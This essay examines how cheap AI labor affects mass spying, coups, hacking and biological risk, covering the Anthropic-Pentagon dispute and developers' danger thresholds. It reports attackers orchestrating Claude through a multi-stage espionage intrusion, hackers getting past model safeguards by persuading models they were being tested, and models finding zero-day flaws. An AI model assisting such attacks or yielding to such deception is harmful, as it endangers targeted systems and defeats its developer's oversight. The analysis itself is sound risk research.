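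The rule fits the Court's decisions fairly well. In the 1980s, the Court let police use beepers to track people on public roads. Tracking someone with a beeper costs more than a third as much as following them with five cars. Using a GPS tracker costs about 1/300 as much as using a beeper.

Critics could object that the rule treats efficient policing as unconstitutional. Bankston and Soltani reply that they welcome ordinary gains in efficiency and object only to a radical increase in police power without new legal limits. Their answer is reasonable because the police could still use trackers with a judge's permission.

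Bankston and Soltani concede that setting the threshold at a tenfold difference in cost is somewhat arbitrary. Their rule is also stricter than Justice Alito's view that short-term monitoring was acceptable. Over a single day, GPS tracking costs $10 an hour and tracking with a beeper costs about $113 an hour, so the rule would forbid even one day of GPS tracking without a warrant.

The rule could also miss a gradual decline in cost. Bankston and Soltani compare each technique mainly with the generation before it. The cost of a fixed AI task may have fallen fivefold a year. At that rate, no year's model would meet the rule's threshold when compared with the previous year's, even though the task would be 25 times cheaper after two years. A judge could avoid this by choosing an earlier starting point, but would have to decide how far back to go.

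### From collecting to understanding

Bankston and Soltani leave out the cost of reviewing what the police collect. An agent who follows a suspect sees him meet someone and notices that the meeting matters, whereas a tracker only records data that somebody has to read.

Schneier's essay *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying* (2023) is about this second cost. It distinguishes surveillance, which records where people go, whom they talk to and what they buy, from spying, which records what they say. Phones and credit cards have already made surveillance cheap enough to apply to everyone. Spying has stayed expensive because a person has to listen to the conversations and make sense of them, and Schneier argues that AI will remove this limit.

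Suppose a government has access to everything that 10 million people write, and each person writes 5,000 tokens (nearly 4,000 words) a day, for a total of 50 billion tokens. At 50 cents per million tokens, roughly the median price in early 2026, a model could read all of it for $25,000 a day. That is about $9 million a year, or less than a dollar per person.

If a human reader needed 15 minutes for each citizen's daily output, the work would take 2.5 million hours a day. That would require about 312,500 readers working eight-hour shifts with no days off. At $50 an hour, they would cost $125 million a day, 5,000 times as much as the model. At $5 an hour, they would still cost 500 times as much.

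The model's real cost would be higher, because the $25,000 covers reading everything once but not writing reports or comparing messages. Carlini and colleagues had a model study the Enron emails closely enough to uncover an affair. Running that test on the whole collection would have cost at least about $20 per employee. At that price, studying 10 million people once would cost $200 million, which many governments could afford but would not spend every day. A government would probably read everyone's messages cheaply and study a few people closely.

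Instead of hiring 312,500 readers, it would have searched for suspicious words and had a much smaller staff read the results. Schneier notes that China has censored social media posts by word and phrase, but that this method was coarse and easy to bypass. The practical gain from a model is that it can follow the meaning of a conversation even when the participants avoid the obvious words.

A model could also find patterns that no word search can. Schneier's example is finding someone who gives similar instructions to several people, and then everyone they pass those instructions to, which would reveal how an organization works. Because governments and companies store the data, they can also choose a target later and read what that person wrote last year, whereas the FBI had to suspect someone before it could send five cars after them.

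Schneier's essay is a forecast and doesn't describe any government already using AI this way. He admits that the tools of 2023 missed important things and got others wrong, but adds that people do too. His main claim depends on only modest AI ability, since summarizing and sorting conversations were among the first things language models did well.

### Software in place of people who might refuse

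In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that the need for cooperation is also a check on seizing power. Even dictators have needed soldiers to fight for them and officials to carry out their policies, and a leader whose soldiers or officials refuse may fall. If AI systems can do this work and are loyal to one person, that person no longer needs to persuade soldiers or officials to cooperate.

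Most of their argument concerns systems much more capable than a clerk, able to match top human experts at planning, hacking and designing weapons. It therefore doesn't fully apply to systems that only carry out known procedures. A model that reads and files documents could replace the censors and analysts who tell soldiers whom to arrest. It couldn't replace the soldiers who make the arrests or surround a parliament, and they could still refuse.

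Developers train models to refuse some requests, but a thousand copies of one model don't provide a thousand separate chances of refusal, as a thousand clerks do. If the model's training makes it refuse an order, every copy will probably refuse and the program will stop, but if somebody removes that training, probably none of them will refuse. In the example of the secret program, replacing 990 clerks with copies of one model therefore replaces 990 separate decisions with a single one, which the ruler may be able to control through the model's training.

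Much therefore depends on who decides what the model will do. Davidson and his co-authors recommend that developers prohibit helping with coups, both in their descriptions of how models should behave and in their terms for government customers. A 2026 dispute over surveillance and weapons, rather than coups, showed how hard it can be to hold a government customer to such terms.

### Anthropic and the defense department

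American intelligence and defense agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The company's terms for the defense department, which now calls itself the Department of War, prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, among other things. In fall 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. The undisputed facts appear in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

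Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the refusal in his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He wrote that the government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI can combine these "individually innocuous" records into a picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a massive scale. This is close to Alito's point about practical protections, because each record was fairly harmless while nobody had time to combine them.

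Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying that the department had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal". According to Zeale's *Trump orders agencies to stop using Anthropic technology*, Under Secretary Emil Michael also argued that the department would never engage in mass domestic surveillance because it was already unlawful.

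These statements don't quite answer Amodei, who was worried about legal surveillance. If the government may buy the records, then a contract for all lawful uses would seem to let a model read them. Michael and Parnell may have meant that any program large enough to count as mass surveillance would break the law anyway. The two sides could agree on the facts and still disagree about what the contract would permit. None of this shows that the department was planning such a program.

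The department's stronger argument was about who should decide. Todd Blanche of the Justice Department wrote that military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Voters did not choose Anthropic, and a company that can veto surveillance could later veto something the public wants. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions and may choose another supplier, but said that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree to its demand. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, Anthropic added that it supported every lawful national security use apart from the two exceptions.

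The restriction was a fairly weak check on surveillance. The California order describes it as purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce it technically or directly see how the department used the model. The department's version kept risk scores for users' requests, but Anthropic had no access to them. Anthropic could therefore be unaware of an illegal order that a human clerk would have read.

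Refusing also hurt the supplier much more than the customer. At a meeting on February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the department had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. A little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth also announced that he would designate the company a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the government exclude a supplier from defense work. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation of Claude* (2026) reprints an April order in which appeals judges described Anthropic's refusal as the "impetus" for the designation.

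But the department couldn't replace Claude immediately. It required Anthropic to keep supplying the model for up to six months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. This dependence gave the company some leverage, but only while the department lacked an equally good alternative.

Two courts have since reached different results under different laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it. She added that the department was free to choose another supplier. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought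 the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing authorized work. The judges did not doubt the company's good intentions but considered them irrelevant under that law.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson disagreed. She thought the law does not treat a contractor that openly enforces its restrictions as this kind of risk (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably rehear the case because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

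Both cases are about what the government may do to a supplier that refuses to help, not whether it may have a model read the records it buys. If the designation stands, other suppliers will have good reason to accept any lawful use, and fewer companies may be willing to refuse, even if several share Anthropic's concerns.

### Whether power concentrates or spreads

Cheap labor can help governments watch citizens, but it is also available to people with little power. The single operator behind the PaperCut campaign got into servers in 48 countries. Citizens can also use cheap labor to examine governments. For example, a small newspaper could have a model read a million pages of government contracts for about $250, assuming 500 tokens a page. A reporter reading a page a minute would need about eight years of full-time work.

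How much each side gains from cheap labor depends on what it lacked before. A government that already holds its citizens' messages and can arrest them lacks only enough trustworthy people to read everything, so cheap reading removes its one remaining obstacle. Dissidents are usually short of readers too, but they also have no access to the government's messages and no power to arrest anyone. A hundredfold fall in the cost of reading may therefore help the government much more.

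For hacking, the result can be the opposite. The PaperCut operator needed no legal authority and little nonpublic data. He was short of labor, and cheap agents gave him the reach of a much larger group.

Access to data is probably the most important condition for surveillance. Governments can demand records or buy them, and a few large technology companies already hold enormous amounts. Citizens can encrypt their messages to keep AI from reading them, but encryption often leaves a record of who contacted whom, and it doesn't protect what people say near a microphone. Laws that open government records to the public give newspapers data they can use to scrutinize the government in turn.

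Computing power matters less if the work stays as cheap as in the example, because a government, a medium-sized company or a rich individual could afford $25,000 a day. If the work required the most advanced models, or constant analysis of audio and video, the few organizations with enough hardware would have a large advantage. They could also refuse to serve anyone they disliked, including their own critics.

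No company can cut off a dissident or a government that runs an open-weight model on its own computers. This takes power away from the companies that sell access to AI, but it also rules out the kind of refusal that Anthropic tried to make.

Legal authority determines what people can do with what they learn. A government that identifies the organizers of a protest can detain them the same evening, but a newspaper that finds a corrupt contract can only publish the story and hope that somebody acts. If the country has independent courts, the story may lead to an official's removal. Without such courts, cheap labor for reading records favors the government, because it can make arrests.

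A poorer dictatorship that could never afford an enormous secret police might gain a great deal from cheap AI labor. One that already employs such a force may gain little extra coverage, though it would have fewer people to fear within its own ranks.

### Law, errors and the need to act

Lawmakers could still limit spying after it becomes cheap. Schneier says countries could prohibit mass spying or pass strong privacy rules, but he is pessimistic because they have done so little about mass surveillance. A warrant requirement of the kind Bankston and Soltani want would restore some of the old limit on how many people officials can spy on, since a judge can't read 10 million applications. Enforcing the law still depends on somebody finding out that officials have broken it, and a program with ten employees has fewer potential witnesses than one with a thousand. To make up for the missing witnesses,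 inspectors would need access to records of what officials asked the model to do.

The model's errors create work for people even when its reading is free. Suppose it wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the country's 10 million people each day, or 10,000 people. If an investigator needs ten hours to clear each false alarm, the government needs 12,500 investigators on eight-hour shifts. That is one twenty-fifth of the 312,500 readers it would otherwise need, but this reduction in labor is much smaller than the ratio of the readers' wages to the model's price. The reduction would be larger if the model flagged the same people every day, because investigators could clear them once and ignore later alarms.

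This limit applies only if the government cares about accuracy. A police force that needs evidence for a trial has to check every alarm. A ruler who wants people to be afraid can punish some of the innocent without checking, so the errors endanger citizens without hindering him. Schneier points out that people who know they are under constant surveillance conform and censor themselves, so the ruler may not have to punish many of them.

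A ruler who can read everyone's messages can still be limited by his capacity to act on them. If the police can arrest only 100 people a day, reading messages doesn't increase that number, but it lets them arrest 100 protest organizers instead of 100 people who happened to attend a protest. Other penalties need hardly any police. Officials can freeze a bank account, cancel a passport or dismiss someone from a public job mostly by changing a record, which software can do on command. Clearing a crowded square still takes hundreds of people willing to do it.

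## What a limit to known procedures would still rule out

Scammers, hackers and secret police mostly rely on methods that other people can study and prepare for. Defenders would therefore have a head start against an AI system that could never go beyond such methods, and in some cases that would matter a great deal.

### Defenses prepared in advance

Suppose a country has 100 electricity companies that all use the same control software. If an attacker uses a flaw that the software's maker fixed a month ago, and 90 of the companies have installed the fix, he can shut down only the other ten, and the 90 can send power to the affected regions. If he uses a flaw that nobody else knows about, he can shut down all 100 at once. The damage could then be far more than ten times as great, because no company would be left to send power to the others.

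OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out which abilities would make a model dangerous, also says that novel cyber operations generally pose the most serious threat because they are "unpredictable and scarce". Scarcity presumably makes them more dangerous because defenders get no practice against them.

A limit to known procedures would prevent the nationwide blackout but not the smaller one, because a published fix doesn't protect the ten companies that haven't installed it. If one of them supplies the capital's hospitals, the smaller blackout could still be deadly.

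A large number of attacks can also defeat a defender who knows the method well, especially if the defense needs labor. A bank that knows exactly what a romance scam looks like may still need a person to call the customer. If its staff can make 1,000 calls a day and 20,000 suspicious payments arrive daily, the bank has to let most of them through or delay many honest customers' payments. Novelty matters most against automatic defenses, because a software fix blocks the millionth known attack as easily as the first.

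### How much harm familiar methods can do

A catastrophe may not require a method nobody has prepared for, because familiar methods could plausibly cause enough financial damage to count as severe harm under OpenAI's framework. The framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Americans reported losing $20.9 billion to internet crime in 2025, so a tenfold rise would bring losses to $209 billion a year. If the Consumer Federation of America is right that unreported crimes bring the real total to $148 billion, a rise of about 35% would bring losses to $200 billion.

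But $209 billion lost by millions of people over a year isn't the kind of catastrophe most people have in mind, and banks and police would have months to respond.

The sceptic has a better case about deaths. OpenAI warns that a highly dangerous new biological agent could kill millions of people, "with few available societal safeguards". Health agencies can stockpile tests, vaccines and treatments for a disease they know, but not for one that doesn't exist yet. Like a software fix, a stockpile protects only the people it reaches. Still, the worst outcomes are probably harder to cause with known methods, and a limit to those methods would make those outcomes less likely.

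### Physical work that more copies can't do

Biology is the hardest case for the argument from scale. A thousand copies of a model can advise a thousand people at once, but somebody still has to do the laboratory work.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much this advice helps beginners. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. For eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on tasks that model the production of a virus. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to the leading models of mid-2025, without the usual safety filters, as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks:

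| | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Completion rate the researchers assumed when planning | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Completion rate they observed | 6.6% (5 people) | 5.2% (4 people) |
| Success at growing cells, one of the three tasks | 55.3% | 68.8% |

The groups differed by one person on the main measure, which could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.759). The result for growing cells came close to statistical significance (*p* = 0.059).

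Because so few people finished, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if models had doubled the odds of completing the sequence, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only about 36 percent of the time. There are also signs the models helped somewhat. The researchers broke the tasks into 22 steps, and on 21 of them a larger share of the group with models succeeded. An analysis the researchers added afterward, combining all the tasks, suggests that models raise the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

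By the end, participants with models considered them less helpful than they had in the second week, and both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. This makes sense if the hard part was physical skill, which is easier to learn by watching someone.

The trial was in some ways easier than a real project. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into a single process, and the researchers had simplified some of the tasks. But the trial may understate what models can do now, because the models it used date from mid-2025 and participants had only four hours of training in how to use them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

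Each participant in the trial could spend up to 156 hours in a fully equipped laboratory, whereas an AI-written phishing email costs about three cents. Free advice from a model removes most of the cost of writing a tailored email but very little of the cost of the laboratory work.

But a lack of physical skill is a different obstacle from a lack of new ideas. The participants were trying to follow documented procedures, and even a very inventive model couldn't have done the physical work for them. The trial therefore counts against the third premise, that no other bottleneck takes over, but it doesn't show that a limit to known procedures protects anyone. Novelty would help an attacker here if a model invented a method that needed less skill. Automation could help without novelty, because if laboratory equipment could follow a model's instructions, more copies of the model could do more of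 the physical work. Hong and colleagues say their estimate may not apply to models connected to such tools.

A biological attack can also be dangerous without many attempts, because a disease can spread by itself. One success could do more harm than a million phishing emails, so a 40 percent rise in the success rate could be alarming even though it wouldn't be a step change.

### Novelty in developers' safety thresholds

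OpenAI's framework has two danger levels. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes High capabilities as those that could "amplify existing pathways" to severe harm, and Critical capabilities as those that could open "unprecedented new pathways". The full framework defines the levels separately for each area:

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without a person, or devises and carries out new strategies against well-defended targets |
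| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole production of a regulated or new biological threat without a person |

OpenAI requires strong safeguards before it releases a model at the High level. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development and says it will halt further development until it has specified them.

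These thresholds date from April 2025. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that by August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical levels. But in late October, Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) still cited the April 2025 version.

The framework gives scale more weight than the sceptics do. Its High level for cybersecurity mainly concerns a large increase in the volume of existing attacks. OpenAI closely tracks a danger only if it is "net new", but an outcome can qualify because nobody could previously have caused it at that scale, at that cost or with so little expertise. The PaperCut campaign might count as net new by that test, even though almost all of its methods were old.

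In biology, a model can reach the Critical level even without novelty, by completing production of an already regulated threat with no person involved. In cybersecurity, both routes to Critical require either unknown flaws or new strategies. A model that could break into every unpatched system in the world within an hour, using only published flaws, would apparently stay at High.

Fraud has no category of its own in the framework, and OpenAI handles persuasion through separate rules and investigations. This is possibly because a tracked danger must cause harm that is immediate or that nobody can feasibly remedy, and small losses that build up gradually may not qualify. OpenAI says its other safety measures cover many less severe harms, but the framework sets no threshold at which a very large number of ordinary scams counts as a severe harm.

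The levels also depend much more on what a model can do than on what it costs. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model OpenAI designated Critical in cybersecurity, and GPT-6.1 Terra followed in October. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI says Terra matches Astra on a test of professional tasks at a tenth of the price per token. Both models are at the same level, and Terra keeps the protections OpenAI built for Astra. But the lower price could matter a lot to an attacker who got past those protections. In the earlier example with an exponent of 1.5, a tenfold fall in the cost per attempt raises the number of victims about thirtyfold.

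Scale is arguably the lesser danger when misuse grows over weeks and the company offers its model only through its own servers. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, suggests that people will probably notice small-scale misuse before large-scale misuse happens. The company can then withdraw the model. Neither condition held in the PaperCut campaign, which spread within hours and used a model from DeepSeek. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so no company could reliably have withdrawn the one used.

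The same critique calls the High threshold for cybersecurity vague and points out that AI could make human hackers far more effective before it automated their work, as happened in the breach of the Mexican government agencies.

In its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, Anthropic distinguishes between non-novel and novel chemical and biological weapons. Such a distinction presumably applies the lower threshold to a hundred attacks with a known weapon, however many people they would kill, and the higher threshold to a single attack with a new one. It also doesn't cover hacking or fraud, where large numbers of ordinary attacks are most likely.

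### Known techniques and the espionage campaign

Anthropic's records of misuse suggest that the number of techniques an attacker uses is a poor measure of how dangerous they are. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analyzed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched the users' activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a catalog of attackers' methods, and gave each user a risk score from 0 to 100. All 13,873 actions they recorded fit a category in the catalog.

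This is weak evidence that attackers mostly use AI for known procedures. The researchers collected the actions to sort them into the catalog, so they could easily have missed any that fit no category. They say the catalog has no entry for an AI system that runs an attack from one stage to the next.

One user, a Chinese state-sponsored group, did this and received the maximum score of 100. The group used Claude against about 30 targets in an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. It used 30 techniques, while the median user used 16. Dozens of medium-risk users used about as many as the group, and several low-risk users used more.

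Guru and colleagues attribute the group's high score to how it organized the work. The group built software that let Claude scout networks, break in, move from machine to machine, collect data and choose its own next steps. People set the overall direction and controlled the final removal of the data.

The score is less informative than it looks. A user can get up to 35 points for intent, skill and other signs of threat, up to 35 for what the model and the way of using it could contribute, and up to 30 for actual or potential consequences. A score of 100 requires full marks on all three, so the group's skill and its choice of government targets must have counted as well as its organization. The scoring also adds points for tools that let a model act on its own, but this doesn't explain why the group stood out, because 80 percent of the users had misused one such tool, Claude Code. Guru and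 colleagues explain that the score measures how concerning a case is, not whether the attack will succeed.

The count of techniques doesn't depend on the score, so it is better evidence that the group's methods were fairly ordinary. The way the group worked was much less common. Only 54 of the 832 users had AI help them move between machines inside a network, the step where the PaperCut campaign slowed down.

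This sort of organization was new for an AI system, and Guru and colleagues call it novel. But human intruders have long scouted a network, broken in, moved to other machines and taken data, in roughly that order.

But organizing familiar steps on a large enough scale can create a problem that defenders have never faced. Suppose 500 burglars use crowbars to force 500 back doors in one city at three in the morning, when the police have 20 cars on duty. The police know this method well, but they have never had to answer 500 such calls at once. Nobody could recruit and coordinate that many burglars, whereas an attacker with hundreds of AI agents doesn't have to recruit anyone.

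This is awkward for the sceptic whether or not organizing known steps counts as a new capability. If it does, AI systems had already gained one by 2025. If it doesn't, a limit to known procedures would not rule out the case that Anthropic scored highest.

The method of organization also didn't stay new for long. The PaperCut campaign and the ARTEX kit both followed within a year. Mother Jones cites a report in The Information that hackers used models from three companies to largely automate attacks on 400 financial institutions in Latin America. They reportedly got around some of the safeguards by convincing the models that they were being tested in a harmless environment. A method that was new for AI in 2025 is now a known procedure, so a system limited to known procedures could use it. The limit would loosen whenever somebody documented a new method.

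### A limit the newest models have already passed

The limit to known procedures is hypothetical. Claude Mythos was finding zero-days by April 2026, and Project Glasswing turned up thousands more serious flaws.

Astra went further, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). It scored 100 percent on a benchmark for building attacks from known flaws. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen some of the test material in training, so it made another test from 20 serious flaws that became public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two zero-days that weren't part of it. In other tests, led by experts, it found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI was testing its own product, but the results fit with what other models have done.

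The flaws in PHP that became public in October 2026 are a less clear case. Mother Jones, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that specialists had noted this type of flaw decades earlier but considered it too difficult to exploit and largely forgot about it. In August, researchers using recent models from Google and OpenAI found a previously unknown way to exploit it. If the main obstacle had been the amount of skilled work involved, then more labor was enough to produce this discovery, and the distinction between new ideas and more labor is less sharp than the sceptic assumes.

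The argument from scale doesn't depend on any of these discoveries, because its four premises could all be true of a model that never found anything new. A model's ability to find new flaws is an additional danger.

The limit may also still roughly describe the models that many criminals use. Mother Jones reports that open-weight models have consistently trailed the best closed ones by about six to 12 months. But a model that can attack only published flaws has a growing number of them to attack. Mother Jones, citing Epoch AI figures, reports that some of the biggest technology companies and open-source projects now disclose about 600 critical flaws in a typical month, up from a couple of dozen a few years ago.
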